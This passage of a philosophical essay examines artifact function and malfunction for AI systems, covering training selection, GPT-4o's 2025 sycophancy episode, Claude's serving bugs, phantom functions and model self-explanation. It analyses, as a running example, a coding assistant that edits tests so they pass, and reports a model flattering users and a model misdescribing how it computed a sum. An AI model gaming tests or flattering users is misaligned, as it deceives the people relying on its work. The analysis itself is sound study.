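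Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related difference. Mutations are random, while gradient descent moves the weights toward lower error. They think this does not matter, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. They are probably right that direction does not matter, since a farmer who chooses which cows to breed also changes the herd in a chosen direction. But the farmer selects among many cows, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single model.

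The philosopher Justin Garson has developed a more general theory of function that does not require copying. On his theory, a thing can acquire a function because it was kept while its rivals disappeared. Young brains, for example, form more connections than they keep. If a connection survives because it did something useful, doing that is its function, even though connections do not have offspring. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau discuss this kind of selection, along with learning from rewards, as an explanation of how animals can represent things their ancestors never met.

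Garson's theory still requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of survival. Without that condition, hard rocks on a beach would acquire the function of resisting the waves, simply because soft ones wear away sooner. So dropping the need for reproduction answers only half of the objection, because training must also involve some competition for the theory to apply.

The individual weights do not compete in this way. They all stay in the network and only their values change. A model's possible responses do compete, because their probabilities must add up to 100%, and one can become more likely only if others become less so. Grzankowski and colleagues make the comparison with evolution explicit. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each response has a learning weight, which grows when the response succeeds. One can treat those weights as the shares of a population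 that behave in each way, and the rewards as their fitness. If a response has share p and reward r, and the average reward across all responses is r̄, its share changes on average in proportion to

p(r − r̄).

This is the standard equation for how a type spreads in an evolving population. Suppose a coding model tries an honest repair 99% of the time and edits the tests 1% of the time. Honest repairs pass 20% of the time and edited tests always pass, so the average reward is 0.208. Editing beats the average by 0.792, while honest repair falls short of it by 0.008. If nothing else changes, editing will spread until it has almost replaced honest repair. In Garson's terms, the model then keeps the habit of editing tests because editing makes them pass, so the habit is for passing tests.

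A real network is messier because all its responses depend on the same weights, so rewarding one response also changes many others. This can make it hard to tell what the training selected. It may have strengthened the narrow habit of editing test files, or a general way of reasoning about how to earn a reward. *Physics of RL* studies these two possibilities with a mathematical toy model. In it, more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to become dominant, even if such reasoning is rare at the start. If real training works this way, it may select a pattern of thought whose function is to obtain reward in any setting.

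Selection among whole models is easier to find. Developers produce several candidates, test them and copy the weights of the model they choose onto many servers. These copies are reproductions in Millikan's strict sense, because a change in the original file would have produced the same change in each copy. Developers then keep some of the chosen model's features in the next model. A product line can therefore have direct proper functions even if gradient descent selects nothing. These functions will be broad, such as being useful for programming, and we can infer little from the choice of a whole model about what any pattern inside it is for.

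Millikan could also answer the objection by appealing to the training algorithm. Developers reuse an algorithm because it has produced high-scoring networks before, so producing them is plausibly its direct function. A new network could then derive its function from the algorithm, as the chameleon's new color derives its function from the mechanism in the skin. The assistant would then have two derived functions that can conflict, one from the algorithm that rewarded it and one from the people who intended it to be honest. Preston rejects derived functions and so could not give this answer.

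### Functions from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the dispute about selection. It replaces etiological functions, which come from a causal history such as training, with deployment functions. An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. For example, if a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the chatbot is for answering factual questions, even if it was trained only to predict tokens.

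This seems to leave out the parts inside the network, because engineers did not design them and often do not know what they do. The proposal's answer is an analogy with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. Forming the structures was the minerals' function because it contributed to that intended result. In the same way, a pattern in a network can have a function by contributing to what the whole system is for.

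The best argument for defining a model's function by its deployment is that this fits what people want to know when they examine a model. Engineers looking for the cause of a false answer usually care about the job the model does now, which may differ from what its training rewarded. Unlike Cummins's functions, deployment functions also allow for failure, because the system is supposed to do what people deploy it for.

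However, the definition gives users too much power to determine a model's function. If using a model to do X is enough to make X its function, a criminal who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails gives it the function of writing them. A refusal would then be a failure, and misuse would be hard to distinguish from proper use. Limiting the definition to people who design or deploy a system would avoid this version of the shoe-heel problem and bring deployment functions close to Millikan's derived functions.

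A complaint like the shop's is better judged by the function that comes from the developer's purposes or the product's history than by a training score. The programmer bought a tool for repairing software and had no say in the training rewards. The training history is still needed to explain why the tool did something else.

### What the flattery in GPT-4o was for

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

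In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

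If that is right, the training selected flattery for its effect on approval. It made agreeable answers more likely because they earned better ratings, and it would have made blunt ones more likely if users had preferred those. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference between what is selected and the property it is selected for with a toy that lets only the smallest balls fall through. The smallest balls are all green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. In Millikan's terms, winning approval would be the flattery's direct function.

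The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. To isolate the cause, OpenAI could have trained the same model without the thumbs-up reward and measured how much flattery remained, but neither account reports such an experiment.

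Approval also helped the update through a second round of selection, OpenAI's decision whether to release it. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it followed the users' response and released the update. Flattery could therefore help the model get released even if nobody at the company wanted a flattering model.

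The update satisfied the reward but failed to meet the standard of the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI chose the Model Spec's standard when it withdrew the update and called the launch "the wrong call", though only days earlier it had let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts.

On Preston's theory, flattery can't become part of what ChatGPT is for after only a few days of use. But if customers had kept paying for the flattery and OpenAI had built it into one version after another, pleasing people would eventually have become a proper function of the product, whatever the Model Spec said.

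## How to tell a malfunction from a design error, a side effect or bad luck

The shop's assistant was supposed to repair the tax software and did not, but an artifact can fail without being broken. A good anti-aircraft missile sometimes misses, and a good car will not start without fuel. Other artifacts cause harm while doing their job. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of malfunction to distinguish such cases, and have argued about whether software can malfunction at all.

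### Failures of a sound artifact

Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, proposes that an event is a malfunction of an artifact if and only if:

1. the artifact fails to perform its intended function, and it is physically possible to perform that function;
2. this happens when a competent operator tries to use the artifact for that function, in the conditions its makers designed it for.

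A protective amulet that fails to harm its owner's enemies has not malfunctioned, because the function must be possible. A computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old doesn't meet the requirement about operators, and a car that has run out of gas doesn't meet the one about conditions, so neither has malfunctioned.

Baker treats a design error as one possible cause of a malfunction rather than an alternative to it. The Ford Pinto, for example, was badly designed, and its gas tank exploded on impact. Malfunctions can also occur because a locksmith cut a key from metal that was too soft, a builder used mortar with too much sand, or a launch damaged a space shuttle's wing.

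Baker calls this definition an initial attempt, and it seems to include too much. Suppose a trained crew fires a missile at the kind of aircraft it was built to hit, and it misses. The miss meets both conditions even if nothing was wrong with the missile.

Ludger Jansen distinguishes having a malfunction from malfunctioning. In *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, Toyoshima and Jansen illustrate this with a car whose ignition plug is soaked in fuel. The car has a malfunction even while it is parked, because it would not start if someone tried. It is malfunctioning only when someone tries and it fails to start. Baker's definition is about events like the failed start. People who call a machine broken usually mean that it has a malfunction, which is a claim about what it can do. A single failure is evidence for that claim, though often weak.

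### Dysfunction and the artifact's type

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) bases its definition on ability. It distinguishes a type, which is a kind of artifact, from a token, which is one item of that kind. (These tokens are not the pieces of text that language models predict.) A token dysfunctions if and only if it is less reliable or less effective at its function than one can justifiably expect of tokens of its type.

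A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable, because it usually starts the car but fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windshield wiper is ineffective, because it works every time but leaves streaks. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if it hits as often as other guns of the same type. A missile that missed its target is not dysfunctional either, provided it was able to hit.

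Each token is judged by the standard of its type, so the ordinary tokens of a badly designed type do not dysfunction. If every pen of a certain model writes poorly on most paper, each one works as well as anyone can expect of that model. Floridi and colleagues would not say such a pen works properly either, and they blame the design. A design error in this sense is a fault in the specification or design, shared by every token made to it.

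Baker would presumably say that the pen malfunctions each time it skips. The disagreement is partly about words, but the narrower definition is more useful to someone who has to fix the problem. A customer can exchange a dysfunctional pen for another of the same model, but if the model is badly designed, the replacement will be just as bad.

### Harmful side effects

Olympus once recalled some film cameras that overheated because of a defect in the flash circuit. The cameras took good pictures but could burn the photographer. Floridi and colleagues call this a misfunction, meaning that an artifact does its job but also has a harmful side effect that could have been avoided.

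Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how a camera does its job, so in their view the Olympus cameras did not fail at their function. If a camera's function were to take pictures without burning anyone, they argue, the definition would never be complete, because it would also have to exclude smoke, bad smells, distracting noises, interference with other appliances and so on. Their argument is convincing for cameras, but less so for a language model whose developer rewards safe answers in training and names safety among its aims. A dangerous answer from such a model may be a failure at part of its job.

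Not every harmful side effect is a misfunction. Cars pollute, but people don't take them to the garage for producing exhaust fumes. Franssen's 2006 definition of malfunction has trouble with this case. It counts a car as malfunctioning if its features give anyone who wants to drive a reason not to use it. This covers cars that won't start and cars that are dangerous to drive, but it also covers ordinary cars that pollute, because pollution is a reason not to drive. Requiring a decisive reason would exclude pollution, but it would also exclude a horrible squeal, which people will put up with even though something is plainly wrong with the car.

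Floridi and colleagues keep Franssen's idea of a reason against use and add that the side effect must be avoidable, meaning that a comparable alternative exists or could exist without extraordinary effort. Squealing meets this condition because cars can run without it, whereas gasoline engines always produce exhaust. They expected that people might come to regard pollution as a misfunction once clean cars were widely available at a similar cost. A car could then begin to misfunction without changing, because other manufacturers had made cleaner ones.

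Misfunction can affect one token or a whole type. A token misfunctions if it has a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it and that normal tokens of its type lack. For example, when a failed seal makes a water heater leak carbon monoxide, the seal dysfunctions and the heater misfunctions as a result. A type misfunctions if its tokens typically have such a side effect and a comparable type with the same function could avoid it. One manufacturer sold a gas range without an adequate heat shield, and it scorched the floor underneath. No part had broken, so the manufacturer had to recall the range rather than repair it. Product law has its own classes of defect, which only partly match these.

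### Can software malfunction?

Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but types a plus sign by mistake. Given 3 and 5, it returns 8 instead of 15. Floridi and colleagues argue that no copy of this program dysfunctions. Their argument has four steps:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it performs worse than one can justifiably expect of its type.
2. Every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so on sound hardware no copy performs worse than another.
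3. If one copy does perform worse, the hardware is at fault and not the software.
4. Any other fault is common to all the copies, which makes it a design error, and the designer is responsible for it.

They add that the program is an adding program, so we should judge it as one, and by that standard it works perfectly.

Floridi and colleagues argue that a single copy of a program cannot misfunction, because there is no normal copy to compare it with. In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* used the same file name as a file that the operating system needed to start up, and thousands of computers would not start. Every copy of the update had the same fault, so in their view no single copy misfunctioned. They allow only that one type of software can misfunction compared with another. For example, a word processor misfunctions if it restarts whenever someone switches from English to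 Hebrew and indents the text, and a comparable word processor does not restart.

It is hard to accept that the program should be judged as an adding program. The plus sign determines what the program does, but on Millikan's theory the programmer's intention gives it the function of multiplying. Wolfram, in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, observes that a program can have a bug only relative to a specification other than itself. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, applies the same reasoning to hardware. Suppose a circuit should give a signal only when both of its inputs are on, but it wears until one input is enough. Dewhurst agrees that the circuit has malfunctioned but denies that it computes incorrectly, because it follows the rule built into its altered structure. Dewhurst accepts that by this standard no machine ever computes incorrectly, but someone with a faulty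 calculator needs a standard from outside the machine.

The argument also depends on the choice of type. Floridi and colleagues compare two word processors by treating both as tokens of a more general type, word processors. The faulty program is likewise a very unreliable token of the type "multiplication program". They also say that a camera model that never took pictures would dysfunction compared with cameras in general, and nothing about software seems to rule out the same comparison. Still, as a practical matter, installing another copy of the program will not help.

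de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, attack two assumptions behind the argument. One is complete control, the idea that software engineers fully determine a machine's behavior through the programs they write. De Haas and Houkes reply that software is now too complex for any technique to find every fault in it reliably. The other is self-containedness, the idea that a program is a separate unit that does not depend on anything else for its behavior. In fact, many people and many other programs take part in creating and running software. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, even if no hardware has failed and no one has made a design error. de Haas (2025), in a short summary also titled *Can't software malfunction?*, adds that there is often no single answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have foreseen it.

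Floridi and colleagues considered one such case, a faulty compiler. A compiler is a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a particular machine. If it mistranslates correct code, they blame the compiler, which is itself software with a design error. They may well be right, but a correctly written program can still fail on sound hardware, and two translations of the same code can behave differently.

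### Faults that nobody wrote

Language models seem to provide an even better case against complete control, because nobody wrote the weights of the shop's assistant the way a programmer typed the plus sign. Nakajima (2019) points out in *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software* that developers do not know before training what a model will be like, and can check its quality only indirectly, by how well it predicts.

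However, the lack of an author casts doubt on only one part of the argument, the claim that any fault common to all copies of a file of weights must be a design error. The copies are still identical, so the lack of an author does not make one less reliable than another.

Some of these faults are clearly design errors. Nakajima hypothesizes that mistakes in the training program show up as distortions in the trained model, and a reward that a model can earn by editing the tests is a similar mistake. But even a well-trained model makes some errors. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), many experts would call misclassification and statistical error features of machine learning as readily as they would call them bugs. If a spam filter misjudges one message in a thousand, its developer may have made no mistake.

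Floridi and colleagues' test for side effects could also be useful here. If a comparable training method would have led to fewer errors at a similar cost, the developer's method has a design error. If no such method exists, the remaining errors are more like a side effect, such as the exhaust from a gasoline engine.

Training can also produce a kind of dysfunction that ordinary programs do not have. A developer who trains a network twice by the same method, but from different random starting weights, gets two different models. Suppose that most models trained this way answer 2% of questions wrong, but one answers 4% wrong. That model is worse than one can expect of its type, although the hardware worked and the method was the same. De Haas and Houkes have this sort of variation in mind. Such a dysfunction would be hard to demonstrate in the largest models, because few developers can afford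 to repeat months of training to find out what result is typical.

### Types and tokens of a language model

To say that a model dysfunctions, we have to decide what the token is and which type to compare it with. There are at least four things that people might mean by "the model":

- The training recipe is the data, rewards, program and settings that the developer uses. Its tokens are the finished sets of weights that it produces.
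- A set of weights is a file that the developer can copy. Its tokens are the copies that run on servers.
- A served copy is one of these files running on particular chips, with particular software and settings.
- A sampled answer is what a served copy produces on one occasion.

A sampled answer is better understood as a performance than as a token. The software picks each word partly at random, using probabilities the model calculates, so the same question can get a right answer one minute and a wrong one the next. A wrong answer may be bad luck, like a missile that misses, and we cannot tell from one answer how often the deployed copy of the model gets things right.

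For a customer's complaint, it is most useful to treat the served copy as the token and the set of weights, run as the developer intends, as the type. The customer uses the served copy, its error rate can differ from that of other copies, and the developer can repair or replace it without training a new model. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) makes the same distinction, between insufficiencies in a trained model and faults in running it that come from the underlying software or hardware. A developer deciding whether to retrain the model should instead treat the recipe as the type and the set of weights as the token.

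### Changing the comparison

Suppose a model answers 2% of factual questions wrong when run as its developer intends, but the copy served by one company answers 6% wrong. A single wrong answer from that copy does not show that the copy is faulty, because copies run as intended also give wrong answers.

A small test would not show much either. If the company asks its copy 50 questions and gets three wrong answers, the measured error rate is 6%, but a sound copy would do at least that badly about 8% of the time. If it asks 1,000 questions and gets 60 wrong answers, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, because a sound copy would give about 20 wrong answers and almost never reach 60.

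Even when the company is sure of the 6%, the verdict depends on the comparison.

| Compared with | Error rate | Verdict on the copy that errs 6% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Other served copies of the same weights | 2% | It dysfunctions |
| Copies with the same incorrect setting | 6% | It is normal for this group |
| Competing models at a similar price | 8% | It is better than average |

Other incorrectly set copies are plainly a bad comparison. Floridi and colleagues similarly warn against judging a broken dart gun by other broken dart guns. Their definition avoids this by referring to what one can *justifiably* expect, although they leave a full account of justified expectations for another occasion. The justified expectation cannot simply be the current average. If the incorrect setting spread to 70% of the copies, the average error rate would rise to 4.8%, but customers could still justifiably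 expect 2%, because the developer's tests had shown that the weights could achieve it.

The company can reasonably compare the model with its competitors when deciding whether to switch. Here the comparison gives it no reason to switch, but it can still ask the developer to repair its copy. Now suppose the competing models answer only 0.5% of questions wrong. Repairing the copy would lower its error rate to 2%, still four times theirs. If the developer could have matched them at a similar cost, the model also has a design error, which changing servers won't fix.

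### The Claude faults of 2025

In August and early September 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chips, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the company holds the versions on all three to "strict equivalence standards", so users had good reason to expect the same quality from every server.

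From August 5, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers then raised this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the error affected some people much more than others. On Amazon's cloud service, it never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

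A separate configuration mistake on servers with Google's chips sometimes gave a high probability to words that should rarely appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in the middle of English answers, and some code contained obvious errors.

The third bug was in a compiler. To choose the next word, the software first finds the most probable candidates, which Anthropic did with a fast approximate method. On Google's chips, a compiler fault sometimes made that method return completely wrong results, so that the most probable word was dropped. A December 2024 fix for a different problem had hidden the fault until late August, when engineers removed the fix because they believed they had dealt with the underlying cause. The resulting errors could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

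The affected copies dysfunctioned under Floridi and colleagues' definition, because they were less reliable than other served copies of the same weights and Anthropic could repair them without retraining the models. The misrouted requests are harder to classify. The servers for long texts may have been working properly for their intended task. If so, the fault lay in the service that sent them the wrong requests.

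The case counts against the claim that copies of the same software can differ only because of hardware, since none of the three bugs was a hardware failure. Floridi and colleagues could reply that the routing program and the compiler each had a design error of their own. They did, but a served copy of Claude is still faulty when its compiler drops the most probable word, just as a water heater is faulty when its seal fails. The case gives less support to de Haas and Houkes's further claim that performance can vary without any design error, because Anthropic traced each bug to someone's mistake.

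Anthropic had trouble establishing that anything was wrong. Its standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could examine. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report from the same weeks, credits detailed user complaints with helping the company isolate the bugs. It also denies that Anthropic ever lowers quality on purpose to cope with demand. If the company had done so, the worse answers would have resulted from a policy, not a malfunction.

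The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 came from faults in the product's design, so a user could not have escaped them by installing another copy of the same version. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced them to three changes in the software around the model. The company had changed how much reasoning Claude Code did by default, told the model to be less wordy, and introduced an optimization that accidentally discarded some of the model's earlier reasoning. Developers who used the models directly, without that software, were not affected. The loss of reasoning affected only stale sessions, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find its cause.

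The shop could make a similar comparison by giving its coding assistant the same repair a hundred times, counting how often it edits the tests, and then doing the same with a copy on other servers. If only the shop's copy edits them often, that copy dysfunctions. If both edit them equally often, they share the cause. The shop could then run the model without the assistant's software to find out whether the cause is in the weights or in the product built around them.

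## Functions that an artifact is credited with but cannot perform

Preston calls a function a phantom function when people credit it to a kind of artifact although no item of that kind can perform it. For example, people hang feng shui mirrors to deflect qi, an energy that believers say flows through buildings. Because there is no qi to deflect, all the mirrors fail equally, and comparing one with another does not reveal the failure.

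Phantom functions are common. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, describes the beaked masks that doctors wore in the seventeenth century to protect themselves from the plague. The masks were based on a mistaken theory of how disease spreads and were useless against the plague, but people kept making them into the nineteenth century. *On the Social Nature of Artifacts* repeats another of Preston's examples, Laetrile, a drug that people in Mexico produce and take for cancer without any scientific evidence that it works. The bug zapper may belong here too. It kills insects, but according to Artiga, some evidence suggests that it does little to reduce the number of mosquitoes nearby and may increase it.

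### The talisman's missing history

Under Millikan's definition, a fertility talisman has the direct proper function of promoting fertility only if earlier talismans succeeded in doing so and wearing one correlates with conceiving. Suppose that 1,000 couples who want a child wear one, and 850 of them conceive within a year, which the carver counts as 850 successes. If 850 of every 1,000 couples without a talisman conceive too, wearing one makes no difference. No earlier talisman brought about a pregnancy, so today's talismans have no direct proper function of promoting fertility. They do not have it as a system function either, because they contribute nothing to a pregnancy.

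It seems to follow that a talisman that does nothing has not failed at anything. That is hard to believe, since people make and sell talismans for fertility, and buyers who remain childless may well want a refund. Preston also can't easily treat talismans like failed prototypes because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, talismans, amulets and medicines that don't work are very common.

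Theories based on intention can explain this more easily. If the carver meant the talisman to bring children, that is its function, and it fails to perform it. Millikan can say the same by giving it a derived proper function. Preston objects that people do not always reproduce such things because they believe in the effect, but sometimes out of tradition or because someone in authority tells them to. *On the Social Nature of Artifacts* adds that some sellers of New Age products probably know that their goods do nothing and only want the money. Artiga replies that an intention can give an object its function without explaining why anyone reproduced it, and that the intention can be a user's. The couple's hopes would then give the talisman its function even if the carver is a fraud.

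### Preston's criterion and its critics

On Preston's 2003 view, a useless talisman does not malfunction, although it may still have a system function, such as comforting its wearer.

She later looked for a way to give such things a proper function. *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* argues that philosophers were wrong to adapt biological concepts such as selection and fitness to artifacts, and that they should study how people reproduce and use things. Her 2013 book contains a criterion, which MacIntyre quotes, that identifies an artifact's proper function as the effect it would need to have for people's pattern of using it to make sense. Suppose that couples who want a child get a talisman, wear it until the woman is pregnant and then pass it on to another couple. This pattern makes sense only if talismans promote fertility, so that is their proper function,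 although every talisman fails to perform it.

Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, argues that the criterion cannot ground two things that define a proper function, its purpose and the standard it sets. Both claims are plausible. A can opener's function helps explain why people make can openers, but no talisman has ever produced fertility, so people make talismans because of what they believe. As for the standard, the criterion identifies what would make the couple's behavior reasonable, but it is not obvious why the wearers' mistake should make a carved stone defective.

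Holm also argues that the criterion is inconsistent with Preston's account of how copies of a new prototype acquire proper functions. The engineer's sonic can opener illustrates a possible inconsistency. If its copies acquire a function only because earlier devices opened cans, talismans cannot acquire one in the same way. If use alone is enough, a device that has never opened a can acquires the function of opening cans once enough people buy it and try to open cans with it. Holm prefers an understanding of phantom functions that Preston had suggested earlier. If promoting fertility is not a proper function of talismans, a talisman that does nothing has not malfunctioned.

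Preston had concluded that phantom functions refute the evolutionary theory, on which an artifact's proper function is the effect that explains why people reproduced earlier ones. Parsons (2019), in *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function*, defends the theory and argues that it can account for phantom functions. Whether a talisman malfunctions on this theory depends on which effect explains why people keep making talismans. Perhaps they do so because earlier ones reassured anxious couples. Reassurance would then be the proper function, and a talisman would malfunction only if it failed to reassure its wearer. An anthropologist could sensibly look for this function, but the couple paid for a different effect, and the talisman would probably stop reassuring them if they learned that it did nothing else.

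Artiga thinks intention is enough to give the talisman its advertised function, but calls this function marginal rather than paradigmatic. The intention must belong to someone with some control over the object, so a person at home cannot make the Eiffel Tower a bird's nest just by thinking of it as one. A function based on intention alone is marginal partly because it explains little. We can predict a good deal about an umbrella's shape from knowing what it is for, but almost nothing about an amulet from knowing that it is for warding off the evil eye. Still, the amulet is supposed to do something, so we can judge that it fails. Artiga thinks Baker goes too far in denying that an artifact with an impossible function can malfunction.

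Houkes and Vermaas would exclude many of these cases by requiring some support for the belief that an artifact can do its job. Otherwise, they fear, a tea bag could have the function of taking someone to the moon. Artiga answers that hardly anyone would ever intend that, and that the requirement gives the wrong result for homeopathy. Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy, contains one part of duck liver and heart to 10^400 parts of water. Scientists who object that it cannot cure anything still assume that it is for curing people.

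That last argument is the most persuasive in the debate because it fits the way people complain about products. But "malfunction" is a poor word for what is wrong with the remedy, because it suggests that the customer should exchange the bottle, when no other bottle would work either. By Floridi and colleagues' standard, no bottle of Oscillococcinum dysfunctions, since all are equally useless.

### How to tell that a whole kind cannot do the job

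A buyer can establish this without deciding which theory of function is right. The steps below follow from the talisman case and the type-token distinction.

1. State the task exactly, including what the product has to work with and what would count as success. Killing insects and reducing the number of mosquitoes are different tasks. So are answering questions truthfully and never giving a false answer, and the second could be a phantom function of language models even if the first is not.
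2. Compare the results with what happens without the product. The talisman's 850 pregnancies mean nothing until someone counts the pregnancies among couples who don't wear one.
3. If the product makes a difference but often fails, and other items of its kind fail as often, the kind is unreliable.
4. If other items of the kind do the job clearly better in the same conditions, this one has a fault.
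5. If no item of the kind makes any difference, look for a reason why none could. With such a reason, the function is a phantom. Without one, it may only be a capacity that nobody has achieved yet.

The last step needs a record of failures and also a reason why even an improved version of the artifact could not do the task. Artiga imagines Gideon Sundback, who invented the zipper, with an early prototype that did not yet hold two edges of cloth together. A hundred failed zippers would have had the same record as a hundred failed talismans. But metal teeth can hold cloth together, so a better design could succeed. A better method of diluting duck liver to one part in 10^400 would still leave no liver in the bottle.

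Whether a kind of artifact can perform a function also depends on how broadly the kind is defined. Laetrile may be unable to cure cancer, but other drugs can cure some cancers. Concluding that "AI cannot do this" after testing one product is like concluding from laetrile that no drug can cure cancer.

### AI products for impossible tasks

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticized people for debating whether AI systems are ethical while assuming that the systems work. Their classification of AI failures lists impossible tasks separately from engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication.

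Raji and colleagues call a task conceptually impossible if there is no plausible connection between the data and what the system is meant to predict. One of their examples is software that is supposed to recognize criminals by their appearance. A task is practically impossible if the necessary data are unavailable. For example, software that predicts where crimes will happen would need accurate records of where they have happened, but the police have records only of the crimes they learned about or went looking for. A judgment of practical impossibility is less secure, because a better source of data could overturn it.

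Software that infers people's emotions from their faces is a harder case, because faces carry some information about feelings. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and found that people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and that a scowl often communicates something other than anger.

This limits how accurate the software can be. Suppose a camera at a call center records 100 scowls that look alike, 40 from angry employees and 60 from employees who are concentrating. Software that analyzes only faces cannot tell the two groups apart. The best it can do is label every scowl "not angry", which is correct 60 times but identifies none of the angry employees. More training won't raise that number, because the pictures don't contain the missing information.

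A high accuracy score can hide the limits of emotion-recognition software. Developers often train and test it on photographs that people have labeled by looking at the faces, so a score of 90% shows that the software can predict what an observer would say about a photograph. That might be useful to a picture library, but the employer wanted to know how the staff felt. A face alone gives at best a weak signal of that, so the software cannot perform the reliable emotion detection advertised in the brochure. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and the law's preamble cites serious concerns about their scientific basis.

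### Asking a model why it gave an answer

If the shop's programmer asked the coding assistant why it changed the 8 to a 9, it would give a fluent reply. Some products present such replies as explanations of what the model did. One tempting argument is that no language model can give a true explanation, because it learns to explain itself from text in which people explain themselves, and none of that text records what happens inside the model's network.

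*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a case that fits this argument. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

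The argument shows that ordinary text does not teach a model to report the causes of its answers, but it does not show that a model cannot learn to. Unlike the employee's anger, which is not in the photograph, those causes are inside the network, where the model might learn to draw on them.

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues tested whether models can report such causes. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options, such as apartments, by giving random weights to the options' features. A model might learn to give natural light a large weight and quiet a small one. When the researchers asked the models how much each feature mattered to their choices, the answers matched the trained weights fairly well. General knowledge of what people like in an apartment could not explain this, because the weights were random. Further training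 made the models' reports more accurate, even for decisions they had not been trained to make.

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar ability that often failed. Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most successful models, detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even with the best settings.

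Language models can therefore sometimes report the causes of their answers, but they often get them wrong. By the steps above, this is an unreliable function rather than a phantom one. The programmer would still learn more from the list of changed files than from the assistant's account of its motives.

Anyone who claims that AI cannot do a task should say which systems the claim covers and when they tested them. An argument that a training method fails to teach models something applies only to models trained with that method, and developers keep changing their methods. The limit on reading emotions from faces is more durable, but a product can get around it by using more than faces. Software that also analyzes an employee's voice, and has a record that a customer just shouted at them, uses information that a camera doesn't capture, so it needs a separate test.

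If a company promised that a model could reliably explain its own behavior, and the model could not, its customers bought a product that could not do its job. This remains true even if the company's next model can.

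## Classifying hallucination

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why models give such answers. The explanation helps to distinguish which errors a developer could have prevented and which it could not.

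### How pretraining leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues start with sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, a task that seems easier than writing. Half the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A model that writes only valid statements must in effect be able to sort them, because it has to select valid statements over invalid ones as it writes. A model that sorts badly will therefore also write falsehoods.

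Any base model can serve as a sorter, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible falsehoods, the sorter accepts a statement when its probability is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of statements that the sorter gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model's output clears the sorter's threshold and how often the training text does.

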